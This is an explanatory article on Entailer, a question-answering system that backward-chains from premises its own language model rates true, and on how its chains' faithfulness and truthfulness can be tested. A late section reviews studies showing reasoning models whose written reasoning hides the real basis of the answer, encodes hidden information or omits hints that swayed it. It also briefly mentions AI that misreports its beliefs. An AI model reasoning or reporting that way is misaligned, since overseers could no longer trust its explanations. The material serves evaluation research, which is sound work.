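# Question answering by backward chaining from premises the model itself judges true

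## What the method does and what it is for

Some question-answering systems do more than pick an answer. They search for statements that would imply it, keep only those that their own language model rates as true, and return the answer with the best surviving support. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, describe the main example, a system of the same name that they built at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. One question in their paper asks which of four objects will hold a magnet. The options are a paper plate, a plastic cup, a wooden table and a belt buckle. Entailer returned the buckle, with this support:

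- A magnet will stick to a belt buckle.
  - A magnet will stick to magnetic metals.
  - A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic.
    - A belt buckle is made of metal.
    - Metal is sometimes magnetic.

The top line is the *hypothesis*, a candidate answer rewritten as a declarative sentence. Each indented line is a *premise*, a sentence that supports, alone or with its neighbours, the line it is indented under. A *step* is a set of premises and the single statement they should imply. The two steps here form a tree called the *chain*, which the papers also call a proof or an entailment tree. The three premises with nothing indented under them are *leaves*, which the system accepts without further support.

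Nobody gave Entailer a list of facts about magnets or buckles. The language model inside it wrote the premises, and the same model then rated them. The work goes in five stages:

1. **Write hypotheses.** Each option becomes a sentence, so four options give four hypotheses, among them "A magnet will stick to a wooden table."
2. **Generate premises.** The model receives a hypothesis and writes a set of premises that might imply it. It can do this several times over, to give the system alternatives.
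3. **Check premises and steps.** The system asks the model whether each premise is true and, as a separate matter, whether the premises would imply the hypothesis if they were true. A set that fails either check goes out.
4. **Extend the chain.** A premise can itself become the statement to support. "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic" acquired its own two premises in this way.
5. **Choose the answer.** Each hypothesis ends up with a *chain score*, a number for how well its chain supports it, and the system returns the option with the highest.

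The wooden table example goes through the same stages as the buckle example. The model will write premises for it too, because it was trained to write premises for any sentence it is given. The third stage is meant to filter out the bad ones.

### What counts as following

Entailer's standard for a reasoning step is *textual entailment*, which is roughly what a person would reasonably infer from reading a text. This is looser than logical validity, and the buckle chain meets only the looser standard. Even if some metal is magnetic and buckles are metal, every buckle could be brass, which isn't magnetic. The step above that one isn't strictly valid either, since "sometimes magnetic" is weaker than "a magnet will stick".

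The computer scientist Ido Dagan and his collaborators gave the most widely cited definition of textual entailment, that a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most probably true". *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) examines whether formal logic could supply a tighter definition and concludes that it could not. If entailment is the logician's "if T then H", which is false only when T is true and H is false, then any true sentence entails any other true sentence, so "Albany is the capital of New York" would entail "Austin is the capital of Texas". If entailment instead means that T could not be true while H is false, a self-contradictory text entails everything, and some good inferences are excluded. "There are Algerians in Paris" ought to entail "There are Algerians in France", since readers know that Paris is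 in France, but it fails this test because Paris could have ended up in another country.

Their own proposal keeps Dagan's human reader but changes the criterion, so that a text entails a hypothesis if someone reading the text would typically be *justified* in inferring the hypothesis from it. The change matters to anyone collecting labelled examples, because asking annotators what people do infer is different from asking what they should infer. Tafjord and colleagues use the looser wording, what "a person would typically infer", and concede that its vagueness adds noise to their training data.

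Korman and colleagues also find that textual entailment is nontransitive and nonmonotonic, and both properties affect chains of inferences. Nontransitive means that A may entail B and B may entail C without A entailing C. Each inference only has to make its conclusion probable, so doubt can accumulate over the steps. A chain in which every step looks fine can therefore end in a hypothesis that nobody would infer from the leaves alone. Nonmonotonic means that an extra premise can undo an inference. For example, "A belt buckle is made of metal" gives some support to the conclusion that a magnet will stick to the buckle, until somebody adds that the metal is brass. The Entailer paper calls its chains "proofs" for convenience, but notes that the word is too strong.

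### Working backward from the answer

*Backward chaining* means reasoning from the statement to be shown down to premises that would imply it. The technique is much older than language models. Its best-known early use was in rule-based expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, which a Stanford group began in the early 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, held most of its medical knowledge as rules of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C". *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a 1984 chapter by its makers, describes two ways of running such rules, which produce the same finished argument but make the program behave quite differently along the way. Given the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C", forward chaining starts from the known datum A, derives B, and from B derives C. Backward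 chaining starts from the goal C, finds the rule that concludes C, takes B as its new goal, and works back to checking whether A is true.

*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that MYCIN's designers chose to reason backward because they did not want physicians to type in a mass of findings and wait for rules to fire. Starting from the goal let the program ask only questions relevant to it, which the physician could usually answer in a word. In the algorithm outlined in the University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, each line of reasoning stops at something already in the database of symptoms or, if no rule leads any further, at a question to the user.

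Entailer also uses backward chaining, but its model does what people did for MYCIN. The model writes a new "rule" each time it proposes premises, whereas MYCIN's rules came from specialists in infectious disease. The model also answers the final questions, which MYCIN put to a physician.

Backward chaining also suits a system that has no list of facts, because it starts from the hypothesis, which is always available. Without such a list, it is not obvious where forward chaining would begin. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *LAMBADA* that forward chaining is hard for language models even when the facts are given, because the model must keep picking the right subset from a growing collection.

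### How a yes or no becomes a score

The third stage needs numbers, which come from the probabilities a language model computes as it writes. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Tafjord and colleagues trained their model to reply "true" or "false" when given a statement and asked for a verdict. They take the score from the probability the model gave to that reply, which carries more information than the reply alone. The score is close to 1 for a near-certain "true" and close to 0 for a near-certain "false", with 0.5 as the dividing line.

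Applied to a single statement, this gives the *direct score*, the probability the model assigns when asked directly whether the statement is true. In one of the paper's examples, "A paperclip is made of steel" gets 0.995. The *step score* applies the same method to a set of premises and their conclusion. Given that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal, the model assigns 0.998 to the conclusion that a paperclip is made of metal. The step score should ignore whether the premises are true. The paper's instructions to human annotators make the same separation, using the example "dogs are animals, animals can fly, so dogs can fly." The inference is valid but the second premise is false, so a good checker would give the inference a high step score and that premise a low direct score.

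A statement counts as one of the model's *beliefs* if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. This definition is deliberately minimal, and the paper says that others would also work. The scores are probabilities of words, and the way the system obtains them does not guarantee that statements scoring 0.9 are true 90% of the time.

One could score the four hypotheses about the magnet directly and return the highest-scoring one. This is *direct answering*, the obvious alternative to backward chaining. It takes far less computation, but it gives the user only a score, without reasons for the answer.

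### The trouble with explanations

A language model can easily produce reasons for an answer, but those reasons may have little to do with it. Another question in the Entailer paper is which animal's habitat is likely to contain peat, and the correct option is the alligator's. Macaw, an earlier question-answering system from the same institute, explained this answer with the statements that peat is found in swamps and that a swamp is a kind of environment. Both statements are true, but neither mentions alligators. Entailer connected alligators to peat with the premises that alligators live in swampy environments and that peat is likely to be found in a swampy environment.

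*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) describes an explanation as post-hoc rationalisation if the model writes it after the answer or in parallel with it, because the answer then does not depend on the explanation. The paper considers chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a grey area because nothing forces the answer to depend on that reasoning. It cites published cases in which wrong reasoning ended in a right answer.

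A second fault, which Tafjord and colleagues stress more than most, is that a model can write a sentence as part of an explanation and then, when asked whether that sentence is true, judge it false. This can happen because writing a plausible reason and judging a statement are different tasks. Entailer addresses both faults. Its chains are meant to be *faithful*, meaning that the chain determines the system's answer, and *truthful*, meaning that the model itself judges the statements true, whether or not they are.

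The hope was that users could find the source of an error and fix it. In a hypothetical dialogue in the Entailer paper, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. The system says yes, because a penny is made of copper and copper is magnetic. This explanation shows the user the false belief that copper is magnetic, whereas a bare "yes" would have shown only that the answer was wrong. The user corrects the belief, and the system tries again using the correction and changes its answer. The paper presents this kind of teaching as a conjecture, though the same research group was already building a system, TeachMe, around it.

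### What was new in 2022

Earlier systems had already chained with language models and reasoned backward, but Entailer differed in where its premises came from. *Braid* (Kalyanpur, Breloff and Ferrucci, 2020), for example, describes a backward-chaining reasoner that answers questions about short stories. In one story, a girl called Zoey puts her plant near a sunny window, and the question is why. Braid turns the story's sentences into logical facts and works back from the question towards them. If it lacks a rule, such as one linking light to a plant's health, a neural model generates one. Like Entailer, Braid could therefore generate some of the knowledge it needed, but its chains still had to end in facts that somebody had put into its knowledge base.

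Selection-Inference, which a DeepMind team released a few months before Entailer, chains forward and assumes that each question comes with all the information needed to answer it. The model selects some of the supplied sentences, draws one conclusion from those alone, adds it to the available sentences, and repeats. When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selection freely, it often made up facts. They stopped this by having the model score the supplied sentences and taking the best-scoring one. Creswell and Shanahan's *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) keeps this restriction. Entailer instead has the model generate facts, since it has no other source of them, and relies on later checks to remove the bad ones.

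LAMBADA, from Google Research, came out in December 2022, after Entailer. It still chains backward over facts and rules given in full as input, and reports a goal as proved, disproved or unknown. Kazemi and colleagues list as future work the case where part of the knowledge has to come from the language model itself, which Entailer was built to handle.

Braid and LAMBADA can stop a chain when they reach a supplied fact. Entailer generates its own premises, so it stops at statements the model confidently judges true, once further chaining no longer raises that confidence. It therefore needs no knowledge base, but the only support for the last premises in a chain is the model's own rating. A chain can end in a false statement such as "copper is magnetic" if the model rates it true. Entailer can also accept outside sentences as context, but it was tested without them.

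Tafjord and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first system whose multistep chains of reasoning are both faithful and truthful. They credit one earlier system, LeapOfThought (2020), with combining stated facts and a model's unstated knowledge, but it made only single-step inferences and did not write out the knowledge it used.

### The question sets

Four collections of questions and facts come up repeatedly in work on Entailer. Two of them are sets of multiple-choice questions that typically require combining several facts. OpenBookQA (OBQA), from 2018, consists of crowd-written science questions, including the magnet question. QuaRTz, from 2019, asks about qualitative relationships, such as what happens to one quantity when another goes up.

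Entailer's model learned what a chain looks like from EntailmentBank, a 2021 dataset of 1,840 multiple-choice science questions, 1,313 of them set aside for training. Each question comes with its correct answer, a hypothesis that states the answer as a sentence, and a tree showing how that hypothesis follows from known facts. The facts come from WorldTree, a corpus of science statements written as plain sentences. Tafjord and colleagues trained the model on EntailmentBank and on extra examples labelled by crowdworkers, then ran it on OBQA and QuaRTz without further training.

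## What "faithful" and "truthful" mean, and how to test for them

Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's chains *faithful* because "the answer follows from the reasoning", and *truthful* because each one "reflects the system's own internal beliefs". Both words have stronger everyday meanings, which readers can easily assume when they see a neat tree of sentences.

### Truthful does not mean true

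A belief here is only a statement to which the model answers "yes", so a chain is truthful if the model answers "yes" to every premise and step. Tafjord and colleagues chose "belief" over "knowledge" because the statements the model accepts may be false.

Other writers on AI use "truthful" differently. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it believes what it states. A system that mistakes a plane for a bird and reports a bird is honest but not truthful. Truthfulness is tested by comparing the system's statements with the world, and honesty by comparing them with its beliefs. By these definitions, Entailer's chains are honest. Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, who built Entailer, later adopted this vocabulary in *BARDA* (2023), a dataset for measuring factual accuracy and reasoning separately. There they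 use "truthful" to mean factually correct, so the word changes meaning between their 2022 and 2023 papers.

The difference matters for the penny chain, whose premises are "A penny is made of copper" and "Copper is magnetic". Copper is not magnetic, and US pennies have been mostly zinc since 1982. If the model answers "yes" to both premises and to the step, the chain is still truthful in Entailer's sense. That chain is hypothetical, but *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) transcribes a similar exchange with the TeachMe system. TeachMe first answered that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. When the user objected that pennies are made of copper, it kept its answer and gave a new reason, that a magnet can attract copper.

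Checking whether a statement is true also requires someone who knows the answer. Even Clark and colleagues wrongly mark "copper is magnetic" as true in a table that illustrates how their dataset works.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI, for two reasons. First, a system rewarded for stating a falsehood could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it, which they call "strategic delusion". This seems a minor concern for Entailer, whose training did not reward it for persuading anyone. Second, an honesty check needs an account of what it means for an AI system to believe something. This applies directly to Entailer, whose account of belief is about as minimal as possible.

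### Three things "faithful" could mean

"Faithful" is harder to pin down, because a reader could take it in any of these ways:

- The answer *follows* from the chain. Someone who accepted the leaves would reasonably infer the hypothesis.
- The chain *decides* the answer. The system returns this option because of the score its chain received.
- The chain *shows the computation*. Its sentences describe what went on inside the network.

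Tafjord and colleagues define "faithful" to mean that the answer follows from the chain of reasoning, but they argue that the chain decides the answer, since the selected answer is "by definition" the one with the highest-scoring chain. This is true because an ordinary program outside the network collects the chain scores and picks the largest. The program can use a premise's direct score lower down in a chain, but it requires at least one reasoning step for the hypothesis itself. Without that rule, an option could win on its direct score and have no chain.

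Even so, the winning chain only partly explains the choice. The belt buckle won the magnet question because its chain scored higher than the chains for the plate, the cup and the table. The buckle's chain explains only the buckle's score, so anyone investigating a wrong answer should also look at the losing chains.

Entailer can only estimate whether the answer follows from the chain, using a step score from the same model that wrote the premises. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a later system that uses Entailer's trained model, and lists bad inferences among the causes of its wrong answers. In one inference, the model combined "Some people don't mind not moving for an hour" with "breathing is a kind of movement" to conclude that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. If a step like that passes the check and its chain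 scores highest, the chain determines the answer even though the answer does not follow from it.

Entailer does not establish that its chains show the model's computation. The network runs separately on each premise and each step, and the chain records the outputs. It does not explain why "A paperclip is made of steel" got 0.995 and not 0.6. Kassner and colleagues say that REFLEX's explanations represent the reasoning of the overall system, without making "any claims about how the internal reasoning of the LLM component operates". The same limit applies to Entailer, although Tafjord and colleagues write of opening "a window into the model's internal state", which could suggest more.

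### Heating ice

REFLEX also brought to light a problem that Entailer's procedure would hide. One test question asks what heating ice does, and the options are that it changes the ice's chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes the ice even colder. The model judged two premises true:

- Heating ice will cause the ice to melt.
- Melting will result in a puddle.

It also accepted that these two imply "Heating ice will leave a puddle". Asked directly about that conclusion, it judged it false.

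Entailer would not detect this conflict, because it scores the hypothesis through its chain and ignores the direct "no". The puddle would score well and might be chosen. That would be the right answer, but the chain would present it as the model's opinion even though the model denies it when asked. Kassner and colleagues conclude that such an explanation is not faithful to the model's own beliefs. REFLEX also resolves such conflicts, which is a separate matter.

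When the model accepted the premises of an inference, it still rejected the conclusion roughly one time in eight. Kassner and colleagues found that in these cases it accepted the conclusion 87.0% of the time on EntailmentBank, 88.2% on OBQA and 85.7% on QuaRTz.

Larger models of the time had the same problem. Clark and colleagues found that when the models accepted both the premises and the step, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 accepted the conclusion 86.2% of the time and GPT-4 93.1%. A much smaller model, GPT-3 curie, scored 98.1%, but only because it accepted nearly everything. It accepted the premises, the step and the conclusion for 2,598 of the 3,000 inferences in the dataset, when by the human labels it should have done so for only 1,178. Interpreting a high consistency score therefore also requires knowing how often the model rejects statements.

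### Losing the guarantee

Since direct answering is cheap and often right, it is tempting to let the two methods compete. Tafjord and colleagues tried a version that works out both the direct scores and the chain scores and returns whichever answer has the most confident score behind it. This breaks the link between chain and answer, as some invented numbers show:

| Option | Chain score | Direct score |
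|---|---|---|
| Belt buckle | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Wooden table | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The table's direct score is the largest number, so the combined system returns the table, even though the buckle has the better chain. If the interface then prints the table's chain under the answer, the user sees what looks like any other explanation, with no sign that another option had a better chain.

In the actual experiment, the returned answer was not the one with the best chain for 16.8% of the OBQA questions (84 of 500) and 14.2% of the QuaRTz questions (about 79 of 557). The combination brought no significant gain in accuracy to offset this.

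These percentages are a minimum for how often the direct score determined the answer, and they probably understate the loss. On the remaining questions, the returned answer had the best chain, but its direct score may still have been higher than its chain score. In that case, deleting the chain would not have changed the answer. A builder who still wants to combine the methods should record which score was higher on each question, and present the chain as the reason only where the chain score was higher.

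### Is a "yes" a belief?

Everything said so far about truthfulness rests on the model's "yes", and there are two good objections to calling that a belief.

The first objection is that Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned the model partly on statements that people had labelled true or false. A critic could argue that when the model labels a statement true, it is only predicting how a crowdworker would label it, and that this reveals nothing about what the model believes.

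The reply is that direct answering and premise checking use the same frozen model and the same form of query. The model is asked whether "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle" is true to get a direct answer, and whether "A belt buckle is made of metal" is true to check a premise. If the "yes" is a mere classification in one case, it is in both. Tafjord and colleagues mention the shared training data to show that their accuracy comparison is fair, but it also means that the verdicts inside a chain are of the same kind as the verdict they support.

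This reply seems right for the fine-tuned model, but it does not show that T5, the general-purpose network that Tafjord and colleagues started from, made the same judgments before they trained it on the labels. Entailer's results also don't show what other models believe, so anyone who wants to know what a commercial chatbot believes has to query that chatbot. Kassner and colleagues suggest using prompts such as "Is s true?" and "Does p imply h?" and reading off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Clark and colleagues queried the GPT models with prompts that contained a few worked examples, and they warn that the results are only as good as those prompts.

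The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the "yes" is unstable. Entailer's model can score a statement alone or with extra text beside it, such as the original question, the answer option and some background sentences, and this text can change the verdict. TeachMe depends on this. It stores sentences that users have supplied and gives the model up to five of them when a related question comes up. Once a user had established that a magnet cannot attract copper, the system answered that a magnet cannot attract a copper pan, with no change to the network. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues designed this as a way for people to correct premises, but it is awkward for the definition of belief, since the same network can count as believing a statement or its opposite depending on the other text in its input.

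Rewording can have a similar effect. Kassner and colleagues open their paper by asking which animal gives live birth, the giraffe or the spider. The model answered "true" for both and was more confident about the spider. It also answered "true" to the statement that spiders do not give live birth. Tafjord and colleagues concede that in such cases it is unclear what the model believes. They leave the problem unsolved but suggest defining belief across questions rather than one question at a time.

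Some definitions of belief are more demanding. Tafjord and colleagues cite the philosophical view that an agent believes a statement if it acts as if the statement were true, and mention a version for language models that would also require a "yes" to the statement's paraphrases and implications. Clark and colleagues similarly argue that a system that states that birds can fly should also state that sparrows and eagles can, and that if it doesn't, it is "somewhat meaningless" to say that it believes the general claim. By this standard, it is doubtful that the model in the ice example believed both of its premises, since it would not accept what followed from them.

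### Tests a reader can run

The simple definition requires only one "yes" from the model per sentence, which is so easy to get that further checks are worthwhile. Anyone who can query the model can run the checks below, which use the premise "Copper is magnetic" from the penny chain as an example.

| Check | What to ask | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | The same sentence, without the question, the answer option or the other premises | The "yes" came from the surrounding text |
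| Paraphrase | "Magnets attract copper" | The "yes" depends on the wording |
| Negation | "Copper is not magnetic", which should get a "no" | The model accepts both sides |
| Consequence | "A magnet can pick up a copper pan" | The model does not apply the premise elsewhere |
| Removal | Whether "A penny is made of copper" is enough by itself for the conclusion | The premise was doing no work |

The removal check tests faithfulness, and the other checks test truthfulness. Recording the scores as well as the verdicts helps, because a premise's score can drop from 0.99 to 0.55 when the model is asked about it alone. The verdict is still "yes", but the chain was built using the score of 0.99.

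Negation needs care with words like "some" and "sometimes". The buckle chain contains the leaf "Metal is sometimes magnetic". Adding "not" gives "Metal is sometimes not magnetic", which is also true, so a model that accepts both sentences has made no mistake. The proper negation is "Metal is never magnetic".

To test whether a step needs a premise, the tester has to remove the premise and have the model score the step again. Recalculating from the old scores isn't enough. Entailer scores a single step by multiplying the scores of its premises together and then by the step score, and since none of these numbers is above 1, dropping a premise can never lower the result and usually raises it. If the new step score stays high, the step didn't need the premise. To find out whether the *answer* depended on the premise, the tester has to run the whole search again with that premise forbidden. If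 the answer changes, the premise mattered. If the same answer comes back with a different chain, that isn't evidence against faithfulness, since the new chain now decides the answer, but it does mean that the user saw only one of several available reasons.

A premise can pass every check and still be false. A model that consistently judges copper to be magnetic will accept a paraphrase of that claim, reject its negation and predict that a magnet will lift a copper pan. To catch the error, someone has to check the claim against an outside source. The checks also can't detect a system that deliberately misreports its beliefs, which is a different problem with its own methods.

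### The written reasoning of newer models

Most AI systems in use today have no outside program that picks the answer with the best chain. Developers train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and researchers have had to find out by experiment how that reasoning relates to the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which the text can mislead. It may justify an answer the model had already reached. Writing it may give the model extra computation it needs, while the words do not describe that computation. Or the choice of words may encode hidden information. No single test catches all three problems. Davies and Bearman reviewed the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that none of the companies reported a comprehensive set of tests.

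A common test plants a hint in the question and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that played on the models' tendency to agree with the user. These rates are uncertain because they depend on how responses are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

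In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity. They compared the probes with a second language model that saw only the written reasoning. On a general-knowledge exam, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at the start and never fell below that. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the final answer did not change.

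Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the text-only reader changed as the reasoning went on. A difference of 0 means that both changed at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier exam and 0.012 on a harder set of graduate-level science questions. So the reasoning was mostly for show when the model could recall the answer, and much less so when it had to work the answer out.

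Those two studies test whether the text shows what drove the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) test instead whether the text *constrains* the answer, and they explicitly separate the two questions. They took correct reasoning from a small model, Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error reached the final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. In most of the mathematics cases, the model went on to the right answer without mentioning the mistake. Results from small models are weak evidence about the largest ones, but Jia and Mu found the same pattern in a Llama model, and a smaller effect in a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

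Entailer's program cannot skip a corrupted premise and return the old answer anyway, because it chooses answers using only the chain scores. If the new premise gets a low score, the chain's score falls or the chain is dropped, and the answer stays the same only if that chain or a replacement still outscores the other options. Entailer's answer therefore always depends on its chains, whereas the degree to which a reasoning model's answer depends on its text varies with the task. But this guarantee covers only how the program uses the scores. The causes of a premise score inside the network could be just as hidden as the ones Boppana and colleagues looked for.

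Explanations that leave out much of what happened inside the model can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, with five other language models as observers. Seeing the explanations reduced the observers' errors by 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places. The same test would suit Entailer. People would see its answer to the penny question, with and without the chain, to find out whether the chain helps them predict its answer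 about a copper pan.

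## Writing hypotheses and generating premises

The belt buckle hypothesis was easy to write because the question ("A magnet will stick to") is an unfinished sentence that the option completes. Most questions need more rewriting.

### From a question to a statement

Tafjord and colleagues trained a separate model to turn a question and its answer into a statement. They used QA2D ("question-answer to declarative"), a dataset that Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) introduced in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*. One example pairs the question "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with the answer "Trader Joe's". To produce "Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries", a program has to connect "where" with "go" rather than "buy" and add the missing "to". A rule-based converter made mistakes such as "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", so Demszky and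 colleagues collected about 100,000 rewritings from crowdworkers and trained a neural network on them.

The network's output exactly matched a human-written sentence only about half the time. Exact matching is a strict test because many questions have several good rewritings, but some of the mismatches were real errors. The network turned "Where is someone overlooked?", with the answer "American society", into "Someone overlooked is in American society". For a question about when Johnson crashed into a wall, it wrote that Johnson *shot* into the wall. Entailer's converter is a larger and newer network, so it probably does better, but Tafjord and colleagues give no error rate for it.

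A true-or-false question yields two hypotheses. An open question has no options, so Entailer first samples several candidate answers from Macaw, an older question-answering system, and converts each into a hypothesis. If the right answer is not among Macaw's candidates, later reasoning cannot recover it. Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer only on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show how well it handles open ones.

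A bad rewriting spoils everything after it, because no later stage checks that the hypothesis still answers the question. Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, found two typical failures in a similar converter:

- **The answer doesn't fit the question.** "How old is the vice president of the United States?", with the answer "Mike Pence", became "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". While Pence held the office, Entailer could have found excellent premises for that sentence, and the option could have won without giving anyone's age.
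- **The answer disappears.** The converter copied a long question about Theodore Roosevelt's party and left the answer out. In a multiple-choice system, every option would then give the same hypothesis, and only luck in generating premises would separate them.

Conversion caused 7 of the 300 errors that Chen and colleagues examined. It is also easy to detect when a statement is missing the answer. When preparing their training data, Tafjord and colleagues threw out a converter's output for any question where two options produced the same sentence. In *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022) appended the answer whenever fewer than half of its tokens appeared in the statement. Neither check would catch the Pence sentence, because neither compares the statement with the question.

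Direct answering starts from the same hypotheses, so a badly written hypothesis can hurt both methods. A builder who compares only the methods' accuracies could miss the problem.

### One model, three tasks

Entailer writes its premises with T5-11B, a network with 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Tafjord and colleagues trained the network for three tasks, and a letter at the end of the input selects the task.

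| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Write premises | "A paperclip is made of metal" | "A paperclip is made of steel"; "Steel is a metal" |
| Score a statement | "A paperclip is made of steel" | Probability that it is true |
| Score a step | The hypothesis with both premises | Probability that the hypothesis follows |

The input for each task could include the original question, background sentences, both, or neither. Training sampled the twelve combinations of task and input equally often. Each hypothesis also appeared in up to four wordings, one written by hand and the others by three converters, which presumably made the model less sensitive to clumsy rewritings.

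### Why the training data includes wrong answers

The positive examples came from the 1,313 training questions in EntailmentBank. Tafjord and colleagues split the entailment trees for the correct answers into single steps, which gave them 4,175 valid steps with about 9,000 true premises. These examples are good for teaching a model to write premises but can't by themselves teach it to judge them, because a model that has seen only true statements and valid steps can get a perfect training score by always answering "true".

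For negative examples, they used the wrong answers. Each question had three wrong options, and an earlier version of Entailer, trained only on the positive examples, wrote a one-step chain for each. It did so even for absurd hypotheses:

- A rabbit has six legs.
  - A rabbit is an animal.
  - Animals have six legs.

If a hypothesis is false, the chain supporting it must contain a false premise or an invalid step. In the flying dogs example, the step is valid but the second premise is false. In other chains, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Crowdworkers labelled each premise and the step separately to locate the fault.

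The 1,313 questions produced 3,939 of these chains. Tafjord and colleagues dropped those with more than two premises to keep the labelling form simple, which left 3,673. Three workers labelled each chain, and three more did so where there was no majority. Dropping the items that still had no majority left 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled steps for the two scoring tasks. This method has the advantage of training the checker on the model's own mistakes, which are the kind of errors it will have to detect later.

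The labels are noisy, though. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, calculated that Entailer's annotators gave the same verdict on a step 70% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. With a much more detailed rubric, their own annotators reached 79% and 0.53. The instructions to Entailer's crowdworkers may also have influenced the labels. The crowdworkers were told that every example came from a wrong answer, which invites people to look for a fault, but also that a sentence only had to be "generally true" in a commonsense way.

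### Sampling several sets of premises

A hypothesis can usually be justified in more than one way, and the first justification the model writes may be poor, so Entailer generates *k* sets of premises and keeps the best. In its most thorough configuration, *k* is 6 for the hypothesis and 1 for premises further down the chain.

With *greedy* generation, the model always writes the most likely next token, so asking again would produce the same premises. Entailer gets variety from *nucleus sampling*, which picks each token at random from the likeliest candidates. Two settings control it:

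- **Temperature (2.0).** This setting evens out the probabilities. At 2.0, each probability is replaced by its square root and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A token that was nine times as likely as another becomes only three times as likely.
- **Nucleus size (p = 0.95).** The model keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.95, and ignores the rest.

A temperature of 2.0 is high, and ordinary writing generated at that setting would tend to stray off topic. It is more reasonable here because the system checks the output before using it.

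Suppose a set of premises for the belt buckle has a 50% chance of passing the checks. If six sets were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. Real samples overlap, so the gain is smaller. The model also generates six sets for the wooden table, and each is another chance for a bad premise to pass the checks. More sampling helps only if the checks reject bad sets much more often than good ones.

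The extra sets also take more computation. With four options and two premises per set, drawing six samples per option means generating 24 sets, then scoring 48 premises and 24 steps. Greedy generation writes one set per option, which is about a sixth of the work. Tafjord and colleagues report about 80 seconds per question for one-step chains with k = 6 on a 48 GB GPU. Sampling always beat greedy generation in their tests, but only slightly, so greedy generation is a sensible default for a first prototype.

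Besides random sampling, a system can vary the premises by forcing each set to start differently. For each user correction it retrieves, TeachMe makes the model generate a set of premises that starts with that correction. It also generates one set with no forced opening. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues did this mainly to make sure the model considered users' corrections, but they point out that it also diversifies the premises.

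### Prompting a general-purpose model

Someone building such a system today would probably prompt an existing model instead of training one. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues give an example prompt, which consists of the hypothesis "Plants require CO2 to make their own food" and the instruction "Explain the last statement with a 2-step reasoning chain". GPT-3 generated the premises that plants use photosynthesis to produce food and that photosynthesis requires CO2 to create glucose. Entailer's trained model generated nearly the same premises.

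The prompt is a good start, but it has two weaknesses. The word "explain" implies that the statement is true, but most of the hypotheses in a multiple-choice question are false. Also, a "reasoning chain" could be a series of deductions that ends with the conclusion itself, whereas the system needs separate premises it can check one at a time.

*INTEGROUND* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more explicit prompt. It calls for "a set of premises that can prove the hypothesis", specifies a machine-readable list as the output, and includes two worked examples. One of the examples is worth avoiding, because a model that imitates it will learn to restate the hypothesis. Its hypothesis is that the earth's rotation causes stars to move relative to the horizon at night, and one of its premises is that the earth's rotation causes stars to appear to move across the sky at night. *INTEGROUND*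 also uses a prompt, rather than a trained converter, to turn questions into statements.

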